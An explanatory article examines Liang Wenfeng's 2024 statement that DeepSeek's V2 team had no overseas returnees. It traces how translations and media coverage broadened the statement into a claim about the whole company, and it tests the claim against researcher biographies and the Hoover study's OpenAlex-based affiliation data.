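# Liang Wenfeng's statement that DeepSeek's V2 team had no overseas returnees

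## What did Liang say about his team, and when?

In an interview published in July 2024, Liang Wenfeng said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had come back to China from overseas. V2 was then the main model of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Liang, a hedge-fund manager, started the company in Hangzhou in 2023. Six months after the interview, DeepSeek became world-famous, and people began to repeat his remark as a fact about the whole company.

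Liang said that the V2 team had no returnees. This is narrower than the claim that DeepSeek as a company has no returnees, or is entirely homegrown, meaning that its staff have studied and worked only in mainland China. Liang's claim can be true even if the broader one is false.

A returnee (*haigui*, or "sea turtle" in slang) is a Chinese person who studied or worked abroad and then came back. Returnees were well regarded in both industries Liang worked in, quantitative finance and AI. Chinese quantitative funds, which trade by computer model, copied an American business, and almost all the leading ones had founders who had worked for American or European hedge funds. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the first of two interviews with Liang by the reporter Yu Lili (于丽丽), describes Liang's fund, High-Flyer, as the exception. AI companies valued returnees because the people with experience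 of training the best models mostly worked in American labs. TMTPost's *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents' New Career Choice* describes US-trained Chinese engineers turning down Silicon Valley jobs to return to China, where Alibaba and start-ups such as StepFun, MiniMax and 01.AI offered attractive positions.

Liang was not a returnee himself. He grew up in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He took a master's degree in information and communication engineering at Zhejiang University and never studied abroad, Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported. He founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan and owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which was unusual for a fund at the time. DeepSeek grew out of this cluster of chips. A business partner quoted by Fortune (2025) remembered a "very nerdy guy with a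 terrible hairstyle" who could not explain why he wanted a cluster that size.

### Two interviews, one remark

Liang seldom talks to the press. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025, mentions only two interviews, both with Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The first came out on 23 May 2023, just after High-Flyer announced DeepSeek, and the second on 17 July 2024. The remark about returnees can only come from the second, because V2 did not exist in 2023.

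DeepSeek had released V2 in May 2024 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Running it cost about 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which Waves put at a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the saving came from a new design called multi-head latent attention, or MLA, which cut the memory the model needed to between 5 and 13 percent of what the usual design needs. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. Waves wanted to know who had built V2 and how a company that hardly anyone had heard of had done this.

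English readers mostly know the interview through *Deepseek*, an annotated translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The introduction places the interview in "this past July" and mentions R1-Lite-Preview, a model that DeepSeek released on 20 November, so the translation dates from late 2024.

### The exchange

In the Chinese text, from Waves (暗涌, Anyong), the reporter began with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Clark had written in May 2024 that DeepSeek had hired some "inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA" (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips). Waves left out the CUDA part, which turned praise for one engineering skill into praise for a batch of unfathomable prodigies. The reporter asked what kind of people had made V2.

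Liang said his team had no prodigies and was made up of new graduates of top universities, interns in the fourth or fifth year of a PhD, and some young people a few years out of university.

The reporter then asked where DeepSeek's people came from, pointing out that many Chinese model companies were intent on poaching people from overseas and that many observers thought the top 50 people in the field might not be at Chinese companies.

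Liang answered, "V2 模型没有海外回来的人，都是本土的" (roughly word for word, "the V2 model has no people who came back from overseas, all are local"). He then conceded that the top 50 people might not be in China, but said that perhaps DeepSeek could make such people itself. The reporter then asked how a young researcher had come up with MLA.

The same Chinese sentence appears in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚 2026), an essay on how Liang talks, so there is little doubt about the wording.

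The second question was about DeepSeek's people in general ("你们的人", "your people"), but Liang's answer was about V2. It is unclear from the text whether he narrowed it on purpose or was just carrying on from the previous question, which was about V2. A reader who remembers the question but forgets that the answer began with "V2" will think Liang was describing the whole company.

The concession also makes the remark more modest. Liang accepted that China might not already have the best researchers, and said that his team had built V2 without them.

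### How the translations differ

At least four English versions of Yu (2024) exist. ChinaTalk published one, and the translator Cosmia Nebula translated both Waves interviews. The China Academy published *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) on 27 January 2025, at the height of the excitement over DeepSeek. The fourth version, which is unsigned, appears in *Unveiling DeepSeek*, posted on a code-sharing site on 5 February 2025.

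| Version | No one back from overseas | 本土 ("local") | The top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk | "doesn't include anyone returning to China from overseas" | "all local" | "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves" |
| 于, tr. Cosmia Nebula | "didn't use any people coming back from overseas" | "all local" | "maybe we can build them ourselves" |
| The China Academy | left out | "domestic talent" | "we aim to cultivate our own" |
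| Yu, unsigned tr. | "none of our talent are returnees from overseas" | "entirely local" | "perhaps we can cultivate them ourselves" |

Cosmia Nebula's version is the closest to the Chinese, and the China Academy's is the furthest from it. The China Academy's version omits the clause about returnees, which is the only part of the sentence that could be checked against CVs, and turns Liang's "perhaps" into an aim. Its heading for the passage is "Built Entirely by Homegrown Talent", while the Chinese heading is about young people doing "inscrutable" things. In the unsigned version, "none of our talent" seems to refer to the whole company, even though the sentence starts with the V2 team.

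ChinaTalk translates the remark accurately, but its translation of the answer just before it is less exact. In Chinese, Liang says that the people who made V2 were *all* graduates, PhD interns and recent graduates. ChinaTalk changes this to "We are mostly" and omits the word "interns". "We" could mean all of DeepSeek, and "mostly" allows for senior people, whom Liang had ruled out.

本土 (*bentu*) means native to a place, and "local", "domestic" and "homegrown" are all fair translations. "Homegrown" is stronger in English because it suggests that someone trained entirely in China, while "local" might only describe where they were hired. The reporter also uses 本土 for Liang in the introduction, to contrast him with fund founders who had worked at hedge funds overseas, and the next clause mentions Zhejiang University. So in this article, a "local" background seems to include both education and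 work.

### What the sentence leaves open

Liang did not say who belonged to the V2 team. The technical paper on V2 credits 156 people, about 105 of them under research and engineering and the rest under data annotation (writing and labelling examples for a model to learn from) or business and compliance. Liang's description of students and recent graduates seems to fit the 105 best, but he gave no number. DeepSeek also had no organisation chart that would settle the question. He told Waves in the same interview that the company had no departments to cross and that anybody could bring in any colleague who was interested. In 2023 he had also said that High-Flyer would lend DeepSeek some staff at the start, and someone on loan could easily have worked on V2 without being counted as a member of the team.

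He did not define "came back from overseas" either. The question was about poaching, so he may have meant only that DeepSeek had hired nobody away from a foreign lab or company. A researcher who took a master's degree in London and then joined DeepSeek as a first job would not disprove that claim, but would disprove it under the usual meaning of returnee, which includes people who only studied abroad. "All are local" suggests the usual meaning, but not decisively.

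Some cases are hard to classify however the term is read. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own border and university system, and 海外 ("overseas") may or may not include it in everyday speech. A Chinese doctoral student who spends a summer at an American lab has worked abroad and come back, but few people would call that student a returnee. Someone who trained for years at an American company's lab in Beijing and never left China is not a returnee by Liang's standard, despite owing much to a foreign employer.

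Whether to count interns as part of the team is easier to decide. Liang included PhD interns among the people who made V2 when he wanted to show how young they were, so it would be odd to leave interns out when checking whether anyone on the team had been abroad.

All this matters because the claim is absolute. A single clear returnee among the 105 is enough to make "no people" false as stated, even if the point behind it still holds, whereas a borderline case would matter little if the wording were "hardly any".

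### Ability over experience

Liang's first interview, fourteen months earlier, helps explain the remark. The reporter said investors worried that the right people for a large-model start-up might exist only in places like OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab, and asked whether he would go overseas to poach them. Liang replied that hiring experienced people was right for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion mattered more over the long run. By that standard, he thought, China had plenty of suitable candidates.

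He was describing how High-Flyer already hired. Its core technical jobs went mainly to fresh graduates and people a year or two out of university. One of its two main salespeople had worked in the German machinery trade, and the other had written back-end code for a brokerage. Liang argued that an experienced person will tell you straight away how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to work it out and may find an approach that better suits the current situation.

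This is a preference about experience, and it relates to geography only indirectly. A company that recruits students and recent graduates, mostly in China, will have few returnees whether or not it considers time spent abroad. Nothing in either interview suggests that Liang turned people away for having studied abroad. In 2024 he named passion and curiosity as the hiring standard and said that many of his staff had unusual backgrounds.

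The strength of this preference is less clear. Xinmin Weekly described an unwritten rule at DeepSeek that candidates with more than eight years' experience were automatically rejected and those with more than five had to be outstanding. But in 2023 Liang had said that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people. DeepSeek may have become stricter than the fund, or the magazine may have described a tendency as a rule. If the rule existed, it would have excluded most of the senior researchers whom rival labs were trying to bring back to China, even if it didn't mention returnees.

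### The transcript of July 2026

A third, much longer text has circulated since July 2026. It is a 42-page transcript of Liang talking to investors, apparently on 20 May of that year, and neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Speech-recognition software transcribed a recording of 3 hours 44 minutes, and an AI system then tidied up the text. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reprinted it, warned that the original did not identify the speakers and that names and numbers might be wrong. 姚 looked for the audio but found no public copy.

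Some evidence supports the record. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in National Business Daily, in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content and the May date. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described the record as officially unconfirmed, citing the South China Morning Post. The record is probably a fair guide to what Liang said, but not a reliable source for his exact words.

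In the transcript, Liang talks at length about talent but doesn't say whether DeepSeek employs returnees. In the copy hosted by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, he tells the investors that there is almost no gap in people between China and the United States, because they are largely the same people. Some Chinese researchers go abroad and some stay, which he calls fairly random. In one garbled sentence, he seems to say that a little over half of the very brightest may leave. A few lines later he concedes that Chinese researchers are behind overall, and blames a shortage of computing power, which gives them fewer experiments to learn from.

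His emphasis was different in 2024, when he granted that the top 50 might all be elsewhere. If leaving is close to random, then having been abroad is weak evidence of how good a researcher is, and a team without returnees is less impressive than it sounded. Liang does not draw that conclusion in the transcript. He plays down his staff, as he had with Waves, calling them a random group of ordinary people and himself a graduate of a university that was not quite the best. He says any advantage DeepSeek had in talent came from how it organised and motivated people, not from their being cleverer.

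Liang tells the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers now spend their time labelling data. If researchers did similar work in 2024, the V2 paper's distinction between researchers and annotators is a less reliable way to decide who counts as part of the V2 team than it seems.

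## How did the remark become a claim about the whole company?

The remark began to lose its link to V2 after DeepSeek released V2's successor, V3, on 26 December 2024 and reporters looked into who had made it. Zhou Xinyu profiled the team for 36Kr, and KrASIA published an English adaptation. Liang had told Waves that V2 was the work of new graduates, PhD interns and people a few years out of university. In the profile, his description of the V2 team becomes a "broad profile of his team", and "unfathomable geniuses", Jack Clark's praise for the people behind V2, refers to the makers of V3.

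The profile doesn't mention returnees. But Zhou had treated one of Liang's answers about V2 as a description of DeepSeek, and Liang's next answer was the remark about returnees.

This was a reasonable shortcut because DeepSeek was small, V3 came only seven months after V2, and many of the same people presumably worked on both. But it is riskier with an absolute statement like the one about returnees.

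### After R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Within days the company's app topped the free iPhone charts in China and the United States. Journalists needed to explain the company, but its founder had given only two interviews.

CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, ran translated excerpts from both interviews on 27 January, but left out the remark. Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, did include Liang's claim, made shortly after the remark in the second interview, that top people come to DeepSeek because it works on the hardest problems. On where the staff came from, Zhao wrote only that Liang "believes in discovering talent within China", citing Liang's 2023 answer that the country had plenty of suitable candidates. This summary is fair, but much weaker than the broad claim.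 The China Academy's translation, with its heading about "Homegrown Talent", also came out on 27 January.

BBC News was also cautious. In *How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley*, Wang and da Silva (2025) cited Chinese media for a team of fewer than 140 people and wrote that the internet had "proudly declared" most of them home-grown. They then quoted Liang on the top 50 researchers but left out his preceding sentence about V2 and his "perhaps". Liang had made a concession and then expressed a hope, but the quotation reads as a confident statement that "we can build people like that here".

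Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (31 January 2025) contains both the narrow claim and something close to the broad one. It quoted Liang's remark as applying only to V2. A few paragraphs later it quoted Marina Zhang, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, who described DeepSeek's founding team and core technical staff as "almost entirely products of China's domestic higher education system". Zhang was talking about the company, and about where its people got their degrees instead of whether they had returned from overseas. She also said "almost", which Liang had not.

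The New York Times went further, reporting that the core team behind DeepSeek "was entirely educated in China, according to its founder", in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Brainpower or state control?* (2025). Wenxuecity (2025) posted what is apparently the Chinese version of the same article on 10 February. It makes a weaker claim, also attributed to the founder, that the core developers and scientists had all attended Chinese universities ("都曾就读于中国的大学"). Someone with a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Texas would fit the Chinese description but not the English one. Liang had made neither claim, as he had spoken about one model's team and had not used the word "core".

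The website College Towns published *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* after its author "kept hearing" that the DeepSeek team had all studied in China. The article quotes Liang's remark in ChinaTalk's accurate translation, including the reference to V2, but introduces it as a comment about building his company, so readers can still take it as a claim about the whole company.

### "139 research and development personnel"

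The bluntest version of the broad claim is in a company profile dated 31 January 2025 by Exovera, a firm that compiles reports from public records and Chinese-language material. Exovera writes, without giving a source, that DeepSeek has "139 research and development personnel domestically, with no overseas returnees".

The number 139 matches Zhou's profile of the V3 team, where it is the number of engineers credited in DeepSeek's technical reports as contributing to V3. So it was a count of contributors to one model, and Zhou put the whole company at about 150 people. The number did not come from the company register, because the registration data that Exovera reproduces leaves the number of employees blank and lists four people with social insurance.

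The number is shaky even as a count of contributors. In the South China Morning Post article *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, Jiang counted 150 researchers and engineers in the V3 report, plus 31 people working on data.

The second half of the sentence almost certainly comes from Liang, whose remark is the only known statement that a DeepSeek team had no returnees. If so, the sentence combines a count from December 2024 with a remark from July 2024 about a different model. The V2 paper listed about 105 people under research and engineering. Even if all of them had worked on V3, more than 30 of the 139 would be people Liang had not been talking about.

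It is unclear who first joined the two halves. Exovera may have done it, or may have translated a Chinese text that already had. The rest of the paragraph suggests that somebody was summarising carelessly, because it contains garbled versions of other things in Zhou's profile:

- A headhunter told 36Kr that three to five years' experience was roughly DeepSeek's upper limit. Exovera writes that the majority of employees have three to five years' experience, directly after writing that most of the team are new graduates, doctoral students or people one or two years out of university.
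- Zhou reported that OpenAI favoured promising people who might lack academic honours. Exovera attributes a preference for "high-potential newcomers without academic honors" to DeepSeek. Zhou's sources described nearly the opposite there, with candidates usually ruled out if they had won anything less than a gold medal in competitions.

The sentence is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek had no returnees in January 2025. It seems to rest only on Liang's remark about V2, although its exact headcount makes it look like an independent finding.

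Outlets repeated the number more widely than the claim attached to it. Both the BBC's report and *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025), a Global Times opinion piece of 9 February, use the phrase "fewer than 140 people", which probably comes from the same count.

### Proof of Chinese innovation

Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, used DeepSeek's staffing as proof of homegrown innovation, as its headline suggests, but it wrote only that "nearly all" the engineers and researchers had been educated at Chinese universities. On 24 February, Xinmin Weekly called Liang "纯粹的国内派" (roughly, "purely domestic") and likewise wrote that almost everyone at DeepSeek had studied and gained their experience in China. In its view, this broke the pattern of Silicon Valley's geniuses leading the most advanced work in AI.

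Global Times and Xinmin Weekly both describe the whole company, so their claims are broader than Liang's. They are also weaker, because "nearly all" allows for a few exceptions. Global Times' claim is the weaker of the two, because being educated at Chinese universities also describes most returnees, who took a first degree in China before they left. Xinmin Weekly mostly excludes these returnees by also mentioning experience. Both Chinese outlets were more careful than some of the English-language texts, which use "entirely" and "no overseas returnees" without qualification.

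Official and academic writers made the same point in other ways. In February 2025, CCID, a research institute attached to China's industry ministry, published a report on DeepSeek's models that profiles seven people, including Liang. Its contents page puts a university in front of each name: Peking University five times, and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Zhejiang University once each. CCID chose which seven people to profile, so the list gives the impression of a homegrown company without CCID having to claim that it is one.

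*How China Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yao, 2025) credited DeepSeek's results partly to "localized talent teams" and open-source strategies. Yao, a scholar at Fudan University, argued in the article that DeepSeek had broken the logic of a monopoly on computing power. It appeared in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper.

Others drew a conclusion about Chinese education. Wenxuecity quotes the title of a Chinese blog post, which claims that DeepSeek's success proves "our education is absolutely awesome" ("证明了我们教育绝对牛"). *DeepSeek's Chinese-Style Innovation Restores China's Educational Confidence* (Wang, 2025) is a commentary in an education journal. The absence of returnees matters a great deal to this argument, because if the key people had trained at Stanford, their work would be weak evidence of the quality of Chinese universities.

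### The homecoming story

In the same weeks, other articles praised DeepSeek for attracting people back to China. On 14 February, TMTPost linked the company's rise to hiring Chinese people who had studied in the United States. Its main example was Zizheng Pan, who finished an internship at Nvidia in 2023 and joined DeepSeek instead of staying in Silicon Valley. TMTPost took the story from the news site Rest of World. Pan's mentor at Nvidia, Zhiding Yu, had helped spread the story by writing on social media that many of Nvidia's best people came from China and "don't have to succeed only in a U.S. company".

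Pan is an awkward example of a US-educated returnee, since College Towns reports that his doctorate is from Monash University in Australia. But he still counts against the broad claim, because he studied abroad, came back and worked at DeepSeek.

TMTPost also described DeepSeek as homegrown. Its article cites DeepSeek as an example of companies "leveraging local talent to rival Silicon Valley's best" and presents Junxiao Song, a core contributor to R1 with a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as local talent. But the last paragraph says China's AI industry is "attracting top-tier talent from abroad".

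The homecoming story soon spread beyond DeepSeek. In March, Rai, Droulers and Lau (2025) reported for Bloomberg that a great many Harvard and Stanford graduates were applying to Manycore, another Chinese start-up, and that DeepSeek's debut had helped attract them. Manycore's co-founder Victor Huang recalled that it had once been hard to hire engineers even from Chinese universities.

In the homegrown story, the lack of returnees shows that China no longer needs American training, while in the homecoming story, returnees show that people with American options now prefer China. The stories contradict each other if both are about DeepSeek's staff and the first allows no exceptions. But a reader embarrassed that China's best students had left and stayed away could find good news in either story, and so had little reason to check one against the other.

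Pride in Chinese researchers extended to those living abroad. Wang and da Silva reported that Chinese social media celebrated Liang as one of "three AI heroes" from Guangdong. Another of the three, Kaiming He, teaches at MIT. Xinmin Weekly ran its praise of DeepSeek's domestic staff alongside figures showing that researchers from China outnumbered Americans at the top AI institutions in the United States, 38 percent to 37 percent.

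The stories are consistent once "no returnees" becomes "few". A company can train most of its people at home and still attract some from abroad, and the success of those trained at home may well encourage others to return. Zhang made a similar prediction in Times Higher Education, that DeepSeek's example would lead more Chinese science and engineering graduates to look for work at home.

### Returnees, local graduates and experience

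DeepSeek also became an example in arguments about whom Chinese employers should hire. The New York Times article contrasts it with the many Chinese technology companies that seek out people trained abroad. However, most of the discussion that named DeepSeek was about experience rather than overseas training.

Zhou's profile compares DeepSeek with three rivals. Baichuan's founder brought his core team from the search company Sogou, StepFun's founder hired former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia, and 01.AI's founding team had worked at Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance. Some of these people had worked abroad, but Sogou and ByteDance are Chinese companies, and Microsoft Research Asia has its main lab in Beijing. All of them had a track record. A headhunter who worked with DeepSeek told 36Kr that it avoided famous names because they "carry the baggage of past successes", an objection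 that applies as much to veterans of a Chinese company like Baidu as to veterans of Google.

The same emphasis appears in a commentary that Huanqiu, Global Times' Chinese-language site, ran after the R1 paper made the cover of *Nature* in September 2025. The commentary used DeepSeek's team, mostly people born in the 1990s, to argue for giving young scientists more responsibility and more early funding. It argued that young scientists do badly in grant competitions because they have few results to show yet. These changes would help a young returnee as much as a young graduate of Peking University.

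So DeepSeek was weaker support for preferring local graduates than the "no returnees" version made it seem.

### Right in spirit, wrong in detail

There is a good case that the people who broadened the remark were substantially right. Their main point was that people trained in China could build a model that worried Silicon Valley, which can be true even if some of the team were returnees. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found in a 2025 brief that nearly all the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left for school or work. The Hoover Institution, its partner in the research, found in June 2026 that this majority had held up as the number of authors grew to 356. Global Times's summary, "nearly all educated in China", is close to correct.

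"No returnees" is inaccurate. The same brief found that about a quarter of the authors had some US experience and that most of those had gone back to China, but Exovera's sentence leaves them out. The New York Times' "entirely educated in China" is also too strong, and attributing it to Liang made it seem that the person best placed to know had vouched for it.

The larger overstatement was that DeepSeek's staffing proved its independence from foreign technology. Zhang contrasted the company with "teams that rely on overseas technological pathways", but its best-known invention, MLA, modifies the attention mechanism of the transformer, which was developed at Google. A team without returnees can still depend heavily on foreign research, and Liang was open about this. He told 暗涌 that China had contributed almost nothing to the real innovation in three decades of information technology, and had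 got used to better hardware and software arriving from a Western-led technical community.

He also gave the education system less credit than his admirers did. He said top people in China were undervalued because the country did so little hard innovation that they had no chance to be noticed. CGTN and Xinmin Weekly both printed that answer, and CGTN also printed his view that no one can teach innovation.

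## Is it true?

The broad claim that DeepSeek has no overseas returnees is false, because it has employed at least one clear returnee since July 2024. The narrow claim about the V2 team may be true but is unproven. No V2 author has a well-documented history of returning from a foreign country, although one important author earned his doctorate in Hong Kong. But nobody seems to have checked the whole team against CVs.

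### Returnees who arrived after V2

Zizheng Pan, whom TMTPost cites as an example of a researcher returning home, is a returnee by any definition. He lists a bachelor's degree from Harbin Institute of Technology's Weihai campus, a master's from the University of Adelaide, a doctorate from Monash University, and an internship at Nvidia from July to October 2023. He became a full-time researcher at DeepSeek in July 2024.

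DeepSeek released V2 in May, before Pan joined, so his arrival does not contradict Liang's statement. But it made the broad claim false within two weeks of Waves publishing the interview on 17 July, if the claim wasn't false already. Pan had been at DeepSeek for about six months when Exovera wrote "no overseas returnees".

Xingchao Liu is probably a second case. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025), an expanded version of the College Towns article, reports that Liu has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin. *Xingchao Liu*, a profile on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists both the university and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek work shown there, such as the image-reading model DeepSeek-VL2, came out after V2. But the profile gives no joining date, so the evidence that Liu arrived after V2 is weaker than for Pan.

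### Junxiao Song and Hong Kong

Junxiao Song is a harder case because he did work on V2, whose paper lists him under research and engineering. According to *Junxiao Song*, a biography on the website of his doctoral supervisor, Daniel Palomar, he earned a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University in 2011 and a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2015.

Song also seems to have been an important member of the team. Palomar, in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, credits him with proposing GRPO, a training method that scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 and most of its other models. This credit needs some caution, because Palomar's list of achievements is almost identical to the one in the biography, which was written with help from DeepSeek-R1, according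 to a footnote in it. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, has several authors, and Tech Buzz China's *SHAO Zhihong (邵智宏)* (2026) identifies Zhihong Shao as the first. But Song earned his doctorate and worked on V2 whether or not he proposed GRPO.

Song disproves the narrow claim only if Hong Kong counts as "overseas", since he studied there before coming back to work for a mainland company. Allen counts the Hong Kong university as Chinese, and TMTPost called Song local talent.

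The second half of Liang's sentence, "all are local", is harder to defend. Song was not educated only in mainland China, so he is not strictly homegrown, whether or not Hong Kong counts as overseas. Liang may have meant only that DeepSeek did not poach people from overseas. The biography does not cover the years between Song's doctorate and DeepSeek, and if he spent them at a mainland company, DeepSeek did not hire him from overseas.

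Song is also an exception to Liang's previous answer, that the V2 team were all students or recent graduates, because he had finished his doctorate nine years before V2 came out. So Liang said "all" when he was describing the typical member of the team, and his next answer, that the team had no overseas returnees, may have been just as loose.

### Bo Liu

The V2 author Bo Liu also has a foreign tie. According to a personal page, *Bo Liu (Benjamin Liu)*, Liu earned bachelor's degrees at Peking University in 2020, worked at DeepSeek as a student researcher, and was a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore in May 2025. The csauthors.net bibliography page *Bo Liu* also lists an affiliation with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

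This does not make Liu a returnee. The page does not give the doctorate's start date, so Liu may have worked on V2 before leaving China. If the doctorate came first, Liu was a student at a foreign university who spent some time at DeepSeek. That would be hard to reconcile with "all are local", but people don't usually call such a student an overseas returnee.

### Microsoft's lab in Beijing

Several DeepSeek researchers trained at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in Beijing. Tech Buzz China (2026) reports that Daya Guo, a V2 author and one of the main researchers on R1, earned his doctorate in a joint programme between the lab and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. He interned at the lab for nearly six years. Zhenda Xie, another V2 author, also interned there. Yu Wu, who leads DeepSeek's alignment team, was a senior researcher at the lab before he joined DeepSeek in September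 2023.

None of this makes them returnees, and they can still count as homegrown. As Allen points out, someone can intern at Microsoft Research Asia without ever going to the United States.

People concluded from the remark that DeepSeek shows what China can do with talent it trained itself. But the lab does weaken that conclusion, because an American company supervised some of the training.

Allen also looked at who had taught DeepSeek's researchers, expecting to find many professors with Western training. Of the 13 advisers in Allen's table, eight had earned all their degrees in China, and the other five had studied or done research abroad, at universities such as Cornell, Stanford and Tokyo. Four of the 13 worked for Microsoft. Like the students, the advisers were mostly trained in China, though less uniformly.

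### What the Hoover study counted

The biographies above cover only a handful of people, but the Hoover study covers nearly everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, which came out between January 2024 and January 2025. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up all 223 people in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers and their authors, and found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201. They used the affiliations, which are the institutions researchers give on their papers, to reconstruct where each person had studied and worked.

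Of the 201 people, 111 (55.2 percent) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had been affiliated with at least one US institution. Of those 49, 31 had a US affiliation for just one year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers and found similar proportions. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had only Chinese ones and 80 had a US one.

There are a few reasons not to conclude from these figures that nearly half of Liang's team had been abroad.

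The V2 paper credits 156 people, so at least 67 of the 223 are not credited on it. Many of the people it does credit were not researchers, and Liang was probably not talking about them. For example, it credits Wang Miaojun, and according to Exovera's company profile, someone of that name became High-Flyer's head of compliance in April 2024.

A foreign affiliation also doesn't mean that someone came back from overseas. Bo Liu has a Singapore affiliation because of a doctorate there, and it would count the same whether Liu went before or after V2.

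The figures for the Key Team avoid most of these problems. The team consists of the 31 people credited on all five papers, so all of them worked on V2, and all but one are listed only under research and engineering. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 28 of them, 14 of whom had spent part of their careers outside China. If that were right, Liang's statement would be badly wrong.

### People with the same name

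It is probably not right, because OpenAlex often mixes up people who share a name. Its software groups papers into author profiles, and if it puts two people's papers into one profile, each seems to have had the other's career too. This is especially likely with Chinese names, because different characters often have the same spelling in Latin letters.

Biographies exist for some of the Key Team, and they look very different from the careers in the Hoover study:

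| Person | Foreign ties in Zegart and Johnston | Biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang Wenfeng | repeated moves between China and the United States | both degrees from Zhejiang University, never studied abroad |
| Junxiao Song | South Korea | Zhejiang University, then a doctorate in Hong Kong |
| Zhenda Xie | eight years across UCLA and Optica | studied entirely in China, interned at Microsoft Research Asia |
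| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft Research in the UK | both degrees from Sun Yat-sen University, interned at Microsoft Research Asia |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University, then a doctorate at Tsinghua |

Nobody at Hoover has called these errors. This is an inference from the mismatch, and it is stronger in some people's cases than in others.

Liang's case is the clearest, because his life is well documented and includes no American career. Xie's is nearly as clear, because Optica is a society for optics researchers, and OpenAlex has probably merged DeepSeek's Zhenda Xie with an optics researcher of the same name. The study lists Guo as moving from China to Britain, back to China, then to the United States, Britain and China again. He went straight from his bachelor's degree to his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen between 2014 and 2023, which leaves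 little time for those moves. The British part may come from his Beijing internship being recorded under the wrong Microsoft lab. Shao's biography rules out a degree from Michigan but not a short visit.

The study also lists more than a decade of affiliations at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York for the V2 author Minghua Zhang. These look like they belong to another namesake, since someone with such a long American academic career would be odd on a team that Liang described as students and recent graduates. But this is only a guess without a biography of DeepSeek's Minghua Zhang.

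Removing just Liang, Xie and Guo would reduce the number of Key Team members with time abroad from 14 to 11. The real number may be much lower, since the other ties include a Japanese university for Jiashi Li, Bangladesh for Kai Dong, and the British arm of the drug-research company Pharmaron for Dejian Yang, one of DeepSeek's main code researchers.

Zegart and Johnston's wider results contain similar oddities. Their list of the authors' American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy. It also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Both names often appear in the small print of papers, so software may have mistaken them for employers.

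Four authors appear never to have studied, trained or worked in China, yet all four are credited on papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Two of them, Erhang Li and Panpan Huang, are V2 authors. The study also counts Peiyi Wang among those who went to the United States and stayed there, although in January 2025 Exovera named Wang as one of DeepSeek's core technical staff.

Merged profiles could also explain some of the study's other findings. It argues that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than people thought, since the average author had 61 publications and the average Key Team member had 71. It also finds that authors with US affiliations were the most accomplished, averaging 101 publications. But a profile that combines two people will have more papers, citations and foreign institutions than either person alone, so one would expect this pattern even if American training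 made no difference.

The update gives another reason to doubt the Key Team figures. It reports that 31 people appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people as before. Yet 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations in 2025, and only 10 did in 2026. Four or more people at DeepSeek may have taken up foreign posts within a year, but it is more likely that the data changed. The update also used a stricter rule for including authors, which may have affected who was on the list.

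### How accurate is OpenAlex?

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They used a language model with web search to compile a list of each scholar's papers, then compared it with the scholar's OpenAlex profile. They measured precision (how many of the papers in a profile belong to that person) and recall (how many of the person's papers are in the profile).

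Recall was above 90 percent in information technology and electronics, the closest field to DeepSeek's. But precision was "not high" in any region, which Zhao and Chen attribute to scholars with identical names. The name "zhang, zhiguo", for example, covered three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. Low precision matters most here because one misattributed paper is enough to give someone a foreign affiliation. Of the Chinese scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none.

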